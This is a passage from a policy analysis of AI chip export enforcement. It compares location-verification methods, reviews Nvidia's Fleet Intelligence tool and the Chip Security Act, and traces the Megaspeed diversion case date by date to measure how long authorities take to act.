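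| Longest total | 31 days | 121 days | 45 days |

A chip stops responding as soon as somebody unplugs it, so the grace period for a reply starts before the chip leaves the building. The chip may still reach China within a week, long before the investigation ends. Detection is slower if the buyer has said that its data centre will be ready in 90 days, because nobody expects a reply until then. No grace period is needed if a chip replies quickly to a server near China, because the speed of the reply is itself evidence that the chip is nearby.

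Checking every day instead of every week would save at most six days, while cutting the grace period by ten days would save ten days every time a chip stops responding. The same arithmetic applies to monthly reports, where the filing lag corresponds to the grace period.

But the grace period can't be very short, because a chip may be silent for harmless reasons. A chip that is switched off sends no reply, whether it is in a Singapore warehouse, on a ship or in Shenzhen. Chips also break, networks fail, and some secure sites keep their machines off the internet. If 0.5% of 100,000 chips were silent for more than two weeks for such reasons, someone would have to account for 500 chips. Since servers often hold eight chips each, that might mean checking only about 60 servers, but a shorter grace period would add more.

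When servers stop responding to location checks, the pattern can help investigators decide where to look first. A single unresponsive server is probably broken. If a whole consignment stops responding on the same evening, that justifies a phone call, although the cause may be a power cut.

For new chips, the seller could set the first check for the date by which the buyer has promised to have them running. This would stop the buyer from indefinitely extending the 90 days in the example, but it would not shorten that period.

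### How CSET and IAPS compare the methods

In October 2026, Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published a study of five categories of location check. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they judged each on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The table splits the fifth category, geolocation, into its three main types and adds the precision that IAPS gives for each.

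| Method | How it works | Precision, according to IAPS | Met CSET's criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the chips | Not rated | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The holder sends chips to an inspector | Not rated | No |
| Video inspection | The holder shows the chips on camera | Not rated | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a list of the holder's chips | Not rated | No |
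| GPS | The chip's position comes from satellite signals | About 3 to 100 metres | No |
| Network-based location | Nearby transmitters or internet addresses suggest a place | About 50 to 500 metres in good conditions | No |
| Ping-based verification | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | About 10 to 1,000 km | Yes |

None of the methods that failed were secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or not accurate enough. This is why the only geolocation method of the three to pass was the least precise. GPS is very accurate when nobody is cheating, but IAPS found that a person could fake a GPS position with about $200 of equipment. Satellite signals are also too weak to get through data centre walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

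Internet addresses are just as unreliable. *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300s, a type of Blackwell chip, at addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava warned that the traffic might only be passing through China while the chips were elsewhere, and said the finding did not prove an export violation. Such addresses are useful leads for investigators but weak evidence.

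The CSET researchers compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. In each scenario, they modelled each method's cost and the expected number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

The ranking is a strong result because it held across every combination tested. However, the evidence comes from 10 million simulations, not observations, and any such model relies on assumptions about how much a visit costs, how many chips an inspector can check and how often a smuggler defeats the pings. Running more scenarios tests the ranking against different values for these, but it can't correct a mistake that all the scenarios share.

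A result per dollar also doesn't show which method finds more chips in total. If, hypothetically, pings cost $1 million and found 1,000 diverted chips, while inspections cost $10 million and found 5,000, pings would find twice as many chips per dollar. But a government that badly wanted to find 4,000 more chips might still pay for inspections. Results per dollar don't measure the smuggling that location checks would deter, either. Feldgoise said that the added cost could put off some smugglers, but that nobody can know exactly how many.

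CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. CSET considers inspections a useful supplement to pings, especially for following up on suspicious results.

The IAPS report *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) looked for methods that authorities or companies could introduce in about a year. On-site inspections work but need a lot of labour, so the report would reserve them for high-risk exports. It describes pings as a cheap source of near-real-time information, but says they provide little information about chips that are being shipped or stored in a warehouse.

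The two studies differ most on video. CSET's researchers rejected it as a location check on its own because it wasn't secure enough. Avellar also warns that a company could stage a video or fake it with AI, but suggests a video call or a visit if a ping gave an odd result. This seems sensible for response time, because an auditor can ask for a video tour within hours, choose which racks to see and send somebody in person if the answers are poor. A smuggler with time to prepare might pass a scheduled tour, so the call would have to come at short notice.

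Exporters could carry out these checks instead of BIS, either voluntarily or as a condition of their licences. Independent auditors could also do so if BIS set up a system to accredit them, but Avellar notes that no such system exists yet.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has built its own location check. As of December 2025, it was an unreleased, optional software update that estimated which country a chip was in from the delay in its communication with servers run by Nvidia, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Nvidia Develops Location-Tracking Tech to Combat AI Chip Smuggling* (2025). The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported that Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for data centre operators to monitor the health and inventory of their chips.

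The product is now called Fleet Intelligence and has been generally available since May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the operator installs a small open-source program on its servers. The program reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, but it can't change anything on the chips. It supports Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but only the last two provide attestation, a signed statement of a chip's identity and condition.

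The H100 and H200 are both Hopper chips, so location checks on them lack attestation and rest on weaker evidence. This may be a limit of the product more than of the hardware, since Transformer reports a successful demonstration of ping-based checks on H100s.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. A neocloud is a company that specialises in renting out GPUs. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Neoclouds are a sensible group to start with, because one of the two likely smuggling routes runs through cloud companies.

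Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, though nobody outside the company has checked the figure. That is only slightly more than the roughly 80,000 chips in the OBON case alone. Even if each GPU counted as three H100-equivalents, together they would make up about 0.6% of the 53 million H100-equivalents that probably exist worldwide at the end of 2026.

Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to an operator that declines. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no published penalties. Nvidia will also continue its own visits to customers' sites after delivery.

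It is also unclear exactly how the tool works out a location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool combines server data with communication delays, much as the first reports described. But TecnoAndroid points out that Nvidia has not said how it will verify locations during audits.

The main delay is between Nvidia detecting a problem and BIS learning of it. The data goes to Nvidia's cloud, and customers can use it to prove where their chips are when BIS audits them. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will see anything between audits. If Nvidia noticed that 500 chips had stopped reporting, it could call the customer the same day, but BIS might not find out until the next audit. With yearly audits, the wait would average six months. Nvidia could tell BIS sooner, but it would be reporting on its own customers and perhaps on its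 own mistakes.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a law that would make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and two House members from each party introduced a companion bill six days later, according to AI Frontiers. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported that the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export.

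The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Act in March 2026. The Act would require chip companies to share credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In June, one of the House sponsors tried to attach a more detailed version to the annual defence bill. That version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), allows much more time than the 2025 bill.

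| Step in the June 2026 amendment | Time allowed after enactment | Latest date if enacted on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible methods | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes a proposed rule | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| Commerce reports on possible improvements | 2 years, then annually for three years | 31 December 2028 for the first report |

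The House does not seem to have adopted the amendment. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two defence bills in October, when the full House had passed its version and a Senate committee had passed the other. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported that the House version had no comparable controls on chip exports. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate version included the Chip Security Act by November, but that the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

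Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the final defence bill. Her sources said the negotiators had made minimal changes and would release the text soon. Congress still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it. Defence bills have passed every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but its final wording could differ from the June amendment.

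### What would trigger a report to BIS

The June amendment is still the most detailed guide to how the system might work. It allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of controlled chips abroad, including each chip's location and current user, and to demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling or exporting them. Commerce could also verify the locations itself. The amendment doesn't set up a live feed of locations to BIS, and it lets the department decide how often companies would send updates.

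The most useful part for response time is the reporting trigger. The final rule "may" require a report to BIS whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, such as China. A chip that does not respond would meet this test. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* summarises the 2025 bill as requiring exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. An exporter could argue that a lack of response alone was not credible evidence of any of these, although according to TechRadar a disabled tracker would have counted.

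The amendment sets no fixed deadline for these reports. Companies would get a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism, but the length of that period would be unknown until the final rule set it, which could be a year after enactment. In the earlier example of an installed chip that stops responding, a 60-day grace period would raise the longest delay from 31 to 77 days.

The speed also depends on which method a company chooses. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the Act for letting companies choose between physical checks and software. The June text accepts pings, periodic audits at the buyer's site, and periodic statements from US companies that keep secure control of their chips. If a company chose one audit a year, a diverted chip could go unnoticed for almost a year even though the company had complied with the law.

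Eastland describes the current version as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". CSET's researchers found that inventory tools were not secure enough. Unless Commerce sets a strict standard in its rule, companies could therefore comply with a method that a determined smuggler can get around. The June text would let Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could ask for frequent pings from a new cloud company in Southeast Asia and accept less from Microsoft.

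### Security, privacy, cost and trust

Nvidia's best-known objection is to back doors and kill switches, which would let an outsider get into a chip or turn it off. Pings require a secret key and a program that can reply, but neither a back door nor a kill switch. Transformer cites a computer security expert who says that Nvidia's chips already contain the key. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's reply to critics, says that the Act "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches.

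That slightly overstates the clause it quotes, which only bars reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or anything else that hinders the chip. A company could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and another law could require one. The clause does mean that location checks under the Act would raise alarms without stopping a chip, unlike the time-limited chip licences some researchers have proposed.

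A more serious security problem is that somebody with physical access to a chip might extract its key and use it to give false replies. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests. It is far too early to say whether the method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips as they age, or against people trying to fool it. Voltgrid News also notes that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. A passed check is therefore good evidence of a chip's location if an ordinary reseller holds it, but weaker evidence if a state does.

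The ping itself reveals little private information, since it gives a chip's rough location but not the data on the chip. IAPS describes the method as a way for owners to make verifiable claims without invasive monitoring. CNAS (2025) similarly recommended it as a way for owners to prove that their chips are not in China. CAIS Action Fund also says that pings do not enable government surveillance.

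The record that the June amendment allows is more sensitive than the ping, because it would link each chip abroad to its current user. A foreign cloud company could reasonably object to having its customers on a US government list. The amendment calls for Commerce to work out how the rule can apply in countries with privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders, but it doesn't specify what Commerce should do if the rule can't be reconciled with those laws.

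Location checks appear to cost little. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the cheaper system uses far fewer servers or relies on existing ones, as the H100 demonstration did with Google's cloud. Spread across a million chips, the highest figure would be $12.50 per chip per year. Investigating false alarms would probably cost more than running the pings.

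Industry groups told Congress in July 2025 that the tracking requirements were "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility review. Eastland writes that an industry group including Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's decision to require its own software makes that claim harder to defend, at least for its newer chips. Critics of the original 180 days said that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, but the June amendment doesn't oblige Commerce to require physical changes to hardware. IAPS thought a software version might be ready in as little as six months.

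The effect of tracking on foreign buyers' trust is harder to measure. If buyers see tracked chips as tools of the US government, some may prefer Chinese ones, and China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about back doors. Supporters reply that BIS could approve more exports if it could check where the chips went, which would give buyers less reason to look elsewhere. The June amendment calls for Commerce to assess whether export rules could be looser for chips with a location check.

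The supporters' argument depends on BIS loosening the rules. A buyer in Malaysia gains nothing from tracking if it still has to wait as long for a licence. Transformer noted in 2025 that Huawei's chips were still far behind American ones in quality and scale, so most buyers would probably accept the checks for now. The amendment would let Commerce waive the requirement if it unduly burdened American competitiveness, but Commerce would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and show that foreign chips were available in sufficient volume.

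## Inspections and investigations, and the time from suspicion to action

Officials have a reason to investigate when a chip stops answering pings, an anonymous tip arrives, or two countries' trade figures don't match, but none of these proves a violation. Investigators still have to obtain records, inspect the chips and often ask another government for help, and then someone has to decide what action to take. In the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, 17 months passed between a US site check and the main US response.

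### From a lead to an action

The Commerce Department says it became interested in Megaspeed through its own monitoring for possible diversion. A fraud case in Singapore in early 2025 began with an anonymous tip, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*.

The next step is often a request to the supplier. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) follows the US inquiry from a request for Nvidia's sales records, to an end-use check abroad, and then to a criminal investigation. It warns companies that officials may examine a buyer's transactions through the supplier's records before contacting the buyer. This keeps the inquiry quiet, but the records are limited by what the supplier knows about its indirect sales.

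Officials and suppliers can then take several kinds of action:

| Action | Who takes it | What it requires | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales stop | A supplier | The supplier's own judgement | That supplier's sales, and its partners' sales only if they know |
| Hold or seizure | Border officers or BIS agents | Suspicion for a short hold, more to keep the goods | The shipment in question |
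| Temporary denial order | BIS | Signs of an imminent violation | The named party's trade in controlled US goods, for up to 180 days at a time |
| Entity List entry | A committee of several departments | Specific facts that point to a significant risk | Unlicensed sales to the named company |
| Criminal charges | Prosecutors | Evidence that can stand up in court | Little directly, unless an arrest breaks up the ring |

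Criminal charges need by far the most evidence. BIS can add a company to the Entity List with much less. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS listed Megaspeed because of a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had occurred. Officials can therefore restrict a company before finishing a criminal case. BIS can also write privately to a supplier and require a licence for sales to a particular customer, which may be faster than a public listing.

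### What an end-use check can find

BIS can check a buyer before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive. In the later check, called a post-shipment verification, an officer visits the site, compares the goods with the paperwork and interviews the people in charge. US officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the company's consent and usually the host government's. Under a policy that BIS announced in 2022, a buyer whose government blocks a check for 60 days can go on the Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can begin the process of adding the buyer to the Entity List, so a blocked check could take up about four months before that process starts.

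An inspector doesn't have to examine every server. If a fraction f of the servers on a site are missing or fake, and the inspector picks n at random from the company's list, the chance of finding at least one problem is about

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 5% of the servers are missing, an inspector who samples 60 has about a 95% chance of finding a problem. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to about 45%, and the inspector would need to sample about 300 to bring it back to 95%. A large diversion is therefore quite easy to find in a day or two, if the inspector chooses which servers to check and can tell a real one from a fake.

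Smugglers can undermine both conditions. The three men charged in March 2026 in the $2.5 billion Super Micro case allegedly staged dummy servers for inspectors, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A sample also covers only listed locations, so it would miss an undeclared warehouse.

A check also shows only where the chips are on the day of the visit. Chips that an officer counts on Monday can be moved on Tuesday, especially if they are still in their boxes.

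### BIS's staff and budget

BIS has roughly 500 to 600 employees, and only about a dozen export control officers work abroad. It carried out around 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal 2023 on all kinds of controlled goods, including chips. Agents on short trips and embassy staff make some of these checks, but if a dozen officers had made them all, each would have made about 125, or one every two working days. CNAS noted in 2025 that a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, although much of the suspected chip smuggling passes through that region.

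BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025. The administration requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, but Congress decides how much BIS gets.

More money would shorten some delays more than others. A second and third officer in Southeast Asia could visit a suspicious buyer sooner and return without notice. More analysts could compare import records with reported stocks every month. But new staff take time to hire and train, so money that arrives in one year may not speed up checks until the next. More money also wouldn't help much when BIS already has the evidence but its leaders have not decided what to do.

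### Trackers in selected shipments

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they considered likely to end up in China. Its unnamed sources said that the trackers were usually in the packaging, but that some were inside the servers in one 2024 shipment.

A tracker covers the period that ping-based checks miss, when the chip is in a crate and switched off. It can report a diversion within minutes or hours, far sooner than any customs comparison. But authorities must suspect a shipment before they can put a tracker in it, so trackers are of little use against smugglers nobody has noticed. Smugglers also know to look for trackers and can leave them behind in an empty box.

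Fast data from a tracker need not lead to a fast seizure. Agents may let a shipment continue so they can find out who receives it and who pays for it, because stopping the first truck could warn the rest of the smuggling ring. Waiting makes sense if it exposes a large ring, but the shipment's chips may reach China in the meantime.

### Megaspeed, date by date

The Megaspeed case shows how long the later steps can take even after a supplier and two governments become suspicious. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The table combines the account from the US Department of Justice (2026) with The Business Times' timeline. Delays are approximate where only the month is public.

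| Date | Event | Since the previous row | Since the first imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Megaspeed's subsidiaries begin importing Nvidia chips to Malaysia and Indonesia | | |
| 2024, month not public | Commerce opens an inquiry | Unknown | 6 months at most |
| February 2025 | Singapore opens its own investigation | Unknown | 8 months |
| May 2025 | Commerce requests sales records from Nvidia | 3 months | 11 months |
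| 24 June 2025 | BIS agents and Singapore police visit Megaspeed; Nvidia blocks sales to it the same month | 24 to 54 days | 12 to 13 months |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imports 17,544 Blackwell chips | 4 to 5 months | 17 months |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce announces the Entity List entry | About 12 months | 29 months |

The site check came fairly soon after the records request. The listing came 517 days, or about 17 months, after the check, almost 60% of the time that had passed since the first imports.

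A BIS official may also have visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia earlier, in September 2024, because of doubts about the size of its purchases, according to an Arabic summary of New York Times reporting, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. US officials worried that some Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, so Megaspeed could have sent it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. Measured from that visit, the listing took 26 months.

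The 17,544 chips arrived 130 to 159 days after the site check and about a year before the listing. An Entity List entry in the summer or early autumn of 2025 would have required a licence for that sale, and BIS would probably have refused it. No public evidence shows that these chips went to China, and no general US licence requirement covered such sales to Malaysia until the November 2026 rule. But the delay let a company under criminal investigation receive some of the most advanced chips on the market, worth $787 million.

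### What the trade records showed

Nvidia had visited data centres to count Megaspeed's chips itself and sent the counts to BIS, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting. The checks covered 12 sites in three countries, owned by eight companies. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that all the chips were where they should be.

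Bloomberg found that import records from Malaysia and Indonesia showed about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia's counts. The largest difference was in Bianca boards, which hold Blackwell chips.

Such a gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show how many chips were smuggled. The 50,000 chips could have been in storage, in transit between sites, or at a site that Nvidia had missed, and some could have been in China. To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator has to find the chips or see documents that show where they went.

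Nvidia then went to separate Megaspeed warehouses and found Bianca boards there. The visits showed that Megaspeed still had at least part of the missing stock, so that part had not gone to China, and that Nvidia's data centre counts had not covered everything Megaspeed held.

They did not establish how many of the 50,000 chips were in the warehouses, because Nvidia would not give a number. If the warehouses held 30,000, for example, the other 20,000 would still be unexplained. Without serial numbers, someone who visits the data centres one week and the warehouses another can also count the same chips twice.

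Nvidia had told officials that it visited eight data centre companies, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's hardware. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant, and Nvidia has declined to say whether it has gone back to the landlord's site. So the warehouse visits made the gap less suspicious but did not close it.

The imports began in June 2024, so a government with the same trade records could have started such a comparison well before journalists did. The calculations would have taken days, but getting the import records and every site's stock list into a comparable form would probably have taken longer.

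### How each side explains the delay

Commerce presents the case as a success for its own monitoring. In their joint statement of 17 November 2026, Commerce and the Justice Department said that Commerce had found the suspicious activity and that Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the site check. They did not explain why Megaspeed had stayed off the Entity List.

Other officials blamed Commerce. The committee that decides on listings can add a company by majority vote. It includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Senator Pete Ricketts said that State, Treasury and Defense had supported the listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that four departments had wanted it for months but that "commerce has the pen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Commerce denies a report that Bessent confronted the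 commerce secretary about the listing at the White House.

The delay in listing Megaspeed may have come partly from a general reluctance to add names to the Entity List. Commerce had added no one since October 2025 and had held off listing several Chinese companies, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Unnamed people told Bloomberg that in late 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work on Megaspeed. By their account, BIS made no progress after that even though it had enough evidence to act. They also said that BIS staff, under an unusual restriction, had to send their requests to Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, or get his approval first. The restriction came in the weeks after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Kessler to ask whether BIS was involved in Singapore's action against a Megaspeed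 executive. It is unclear whether Teter asked for anything more, and the timing alone does not show that his call caused the restriction. A BIS spokesperson said that the agency does all its enforcement "strictly by the book".

Prosecutors can have good reasons to ask for a pause, because a second agency might interview the same witnesses or reveal what investigators know, and a public listing can lead suspects to destroy records. But in this case secrecy had lost much of its value by June 2025, when agents interviewed Megaspeed's management, and it lost more in October 2025, when the New York Times made the inquiry public. The listing came 410 days after that report.

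Nvidia emphasises that it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 without being ordered to. It had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and says the answer was no. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in December 2026 that the block followed a visit during which Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look at some boxes. Nvidia says it also asked BIS for permission before replacing Megaspeed's failed parts under warranty.

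However, Nvidia did not mention the block when it told journalists in October 2025 that it had found no reason to believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. Huang told senators that he had learned of the block "sometime later" but could not recall when, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He had known of the government inquiries since 2024.

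The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that Singapore's police opened an investigation in February 2025 into several companies' declarations about server purchases, and that Singapore says it learned of US interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the June site check. This conflicts with the New York Times' reporting that US officials passed their concerns to Singapore after the September 2024 visit. Both could be true if the concerns were vague or reached a different office. If Singapore's account is right, the two governments investigated the same company for at least four months before Singapore knew of the US investigation.

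Singapore does not enforce another country's export controls, so its police were looking for fraud under Singapore's own law. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and the police needed foreign records to find out whether that was their final destination. They say they received "limited cooperation" from Super Micro. They asked US authorities for help on 7 July 2025, and repeatedly from September, but had received little by November 2026, about 16 months after the first request. Super Micro says it has engaged with every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*.

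Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and complies with US export controls. It says it cooperated with BIS inspections and hired a US law firm to count its chips and check its compliance, as Mohan reports in *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips*. It also told Bloomberg that it had tried to contact the US government and received no reply.

Megaspeed and Singapore disagree about whether Singapore's investigation into diversion has ended. Megaspeed says it ended in 2026 with no action against the company. Singapore says its police decided in February 2026 that they had too little evidence of declaration offences by one former executive, Alice Huang, whom they warned for giving inaccurate information about her role. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people was still open in November.

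### Missing data, unshared data and decisions

These delays had different causes, so faster tracking would have shortened only some of them.

| Delay or gap | Kind | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside Megaspeed could say how many chips were in its warehouses or when it would use them | Missing data | An independent count with serial numbers |
| Singapore did not know where the servers went after Malaysia | Missing data | Malaysian transfer and export records |
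| Nvidia's counts left out about 50,000 chips | Data not shared | Import records and assemblers' sales lists |
| Nvidia may not have told its assembly partners about the sales block | Data not shared | One message to each partner |
| Singapore says it did not know of the US inquiry for months | Data not shared | An early call between the two governments |
| Singapore waited for Super Micro's records | Data not shared | A prompt reply from the company or US authorities |
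| BIS reportedly paused its work | Decision | A date for reviewing the pause |
| Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List | Decision | A deadline for the committee |

Registries and location checks would supply the missing data, but location checks would not have helped much here because many of the chips were in storage. A registry might have helped more if the assemblers had recorded their sales in it and someone had compared those records with a count of the chips.

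Nvidia had blocked the buyer about five months before its assembly partner supplied the 17,544 chips. A shared list of blocked buyers would cost almost nothing compared with a tracking system, although a supplier might worry that a buyer it wrongly named would sue.

A company's refusal to share data also slowed a related inquiry. In November 2026, Bloomberg found the serial number of a GB300 rack, which holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, in Chinese loan documents. A public warranty database identified the maker as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Gigabyte declined to say who had bought the rack or when, citing company policy. The rack was in a Shanghai data centre with links to Megaspeed, but it is unclear how it got there. Gigabyte's sales records probably show the first buyer. A journalist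 has to rely on leaks, but an official with the power to demand those records could identify the buyer within days.

The decision not to list Megaspeed accounts for the longest delay clearly visible from outside. Investigators may have been collecting evidence for part of those 17 months. But once the case had the attention of senior officials, the listing came quickly, about two weeks after the case became a major public scandal. Commerce may have prepared the papers earlier, which would make the wait harder to explain.

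Ricketts proposed a bill that would force a listing decision within 30 days, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. If the 30 days had started with the site check, the deadline would have been 24 July 2025, more than three months before the November imports. But a deadline could also lead officials to refuse a listing because they had not finished checking, or to list an innocent company, which would then lose access to US chips and parts. A temporary restriction that lapses unless officials renew it would carry less risk.

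The scope of the listing is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that Megaspeed's entry lacked the usual footnote for goods made abroad with US technology. The omission could matter a great deal, because companies outside the United States make most AI chips and assemble many of the servers. BIS rejects his reading and says that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip without a licence is now illegal, wherever the chip was made.

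### No charges yet, and more expected

Prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed by early December 2026. The Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia and some of its employees for information about Megaspeed and Super Micro, according to RedState's *Nvidia, Employees Subpoenaed in DOJ Probes Into Illegal AI Chip Exports* (2026), which relays a CNN report. CNN's sources said Nvidia and the employees had cooperated, and that the department expected to charge people tied to Megaspeed soon. The attorney general said the subpoenas did not mean Nvidia had done anything wrong.

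Charges filed at the end of December 2026 would come 30 months after Megaspeed's first imports and 18 months after the site check. Megaspeed or its former staff could still contest them in court.

### How long charged cases took

Other smuggling cases have led to charges, some much sooner. Times in the table start from the first act that prosecutors allege, which may be a false statement to a supplier shortly before a shipment. The ranges are wide where only the year is public. The figures do not depend on whether the defendants are guilty.

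| Case | First alleged act | Charges | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two men in Singapore, over orders from server makers | 2024 | 27 February 2025 | 2 to 14 months |
| A third man in the same Singapore case | 2023 | 27 February 2025 | 14 to 26 months |
| Three Aperia companies in Singapore | November 2023 | Police announced them on 1 July 2026 | 31 to 32 months |
| Greg Lui in the United States | 2023 | October 2026 | 33 to 46 months |

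The final stage of the three men's case was unusually quick. Police raided 22 places on 26 February 2025, and prosecutors charged the men the next day, before the investigation was complete. Four months later, police had examined only 35 of 53 electronic devices and were still waiting for some replies from foreign agencies, according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia chip scandal* (2025). The prosecution asked for eight more weeks, which is about how long the remaining 18 devices would take at the same pace.

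Charging early can stop suspects from leaving and may frighten off their partners, but a case charged quickly may still take a long time to prove. US prosecutors often keep an indictment secret until they can make arrests, so the delay before the public announcement may include months when most of the evidence was ready.

The charge date can also be a poor guide to when the shipments stopped. In the $2.5 billion case, BIS's hold came long before the indictment. The hold date is a better measure of response time than the charge date, but agencies seldom publish it.

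Charged cases are also not a representative sample. They leave out smuggling that nobody has noticed, which may be most of it, as well as investigations that ended without charges or are still open. A table of charged cases in early December 2026 would omit Megaspeed, although that inquiry had already lasted about two years. If five investigations led to charges after 12 months each and five others were still open after 30, the charged cases would average 12 months, but the average for all ten would eventually be at least 21.

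Some omissions bias the figures the other way. If officers find a suspicious crate at the airport and detain it, the response may take a day and never lead to a charge. Prosecutors also have reason to choose large cases with good documents and a defendant they can arrest. In the $2.5 billion case, one of the three defendants was still a fugitive when the Justice Department announced the charges.

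There are also few cases. Commerce and Justice counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration by November 2026. The investigations include one into an alleged ring that dealt in $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, which prosecutors broke up in December 2025, according to Protos' *YouTube beat Wall Street to the Nvidia scandal*. A few more cases, or one very old one, could change the typical delay considerably. The figures show that smuggling can continue for one to three years before anyone is charged, but they can't show how long the average diversion lasts before someone stops it.

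## Changing the rules before buyers react

A new rule can restrict every buyer at once, including smugglers that no investigator has noticed. But it also gives buyers a reason to order, ship or store chips before it takes effect. Tracking shows this lawful rush only as a rise in quantities. The government controls how long the rush can last by choosing how much time to leave between announcing the rule and applying it.

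### How many chips escape the rule

Suppose a notice period lasts N weeks, buyers in the affected countries normally receive r chips a week, and the rush multiplies deliveries by m. The number of chips that arrive before the rule applies is

E = N × r × m.

N × r of these would have arrived anyway, and the rush adds the other N × r × (m − 1). The table uses illustrative figures of 2,000 chips in a normal week and twice as many during the rush.

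| Notice period | Chips that escape the rule | Chips added by the rush |
|---|---|---|
| Half a week | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 weeks | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| 17 weeks | 68,000 | 34,000 |

Half the chips in this example would escape even if nobody hurried, simply because the rule does not apply yet.

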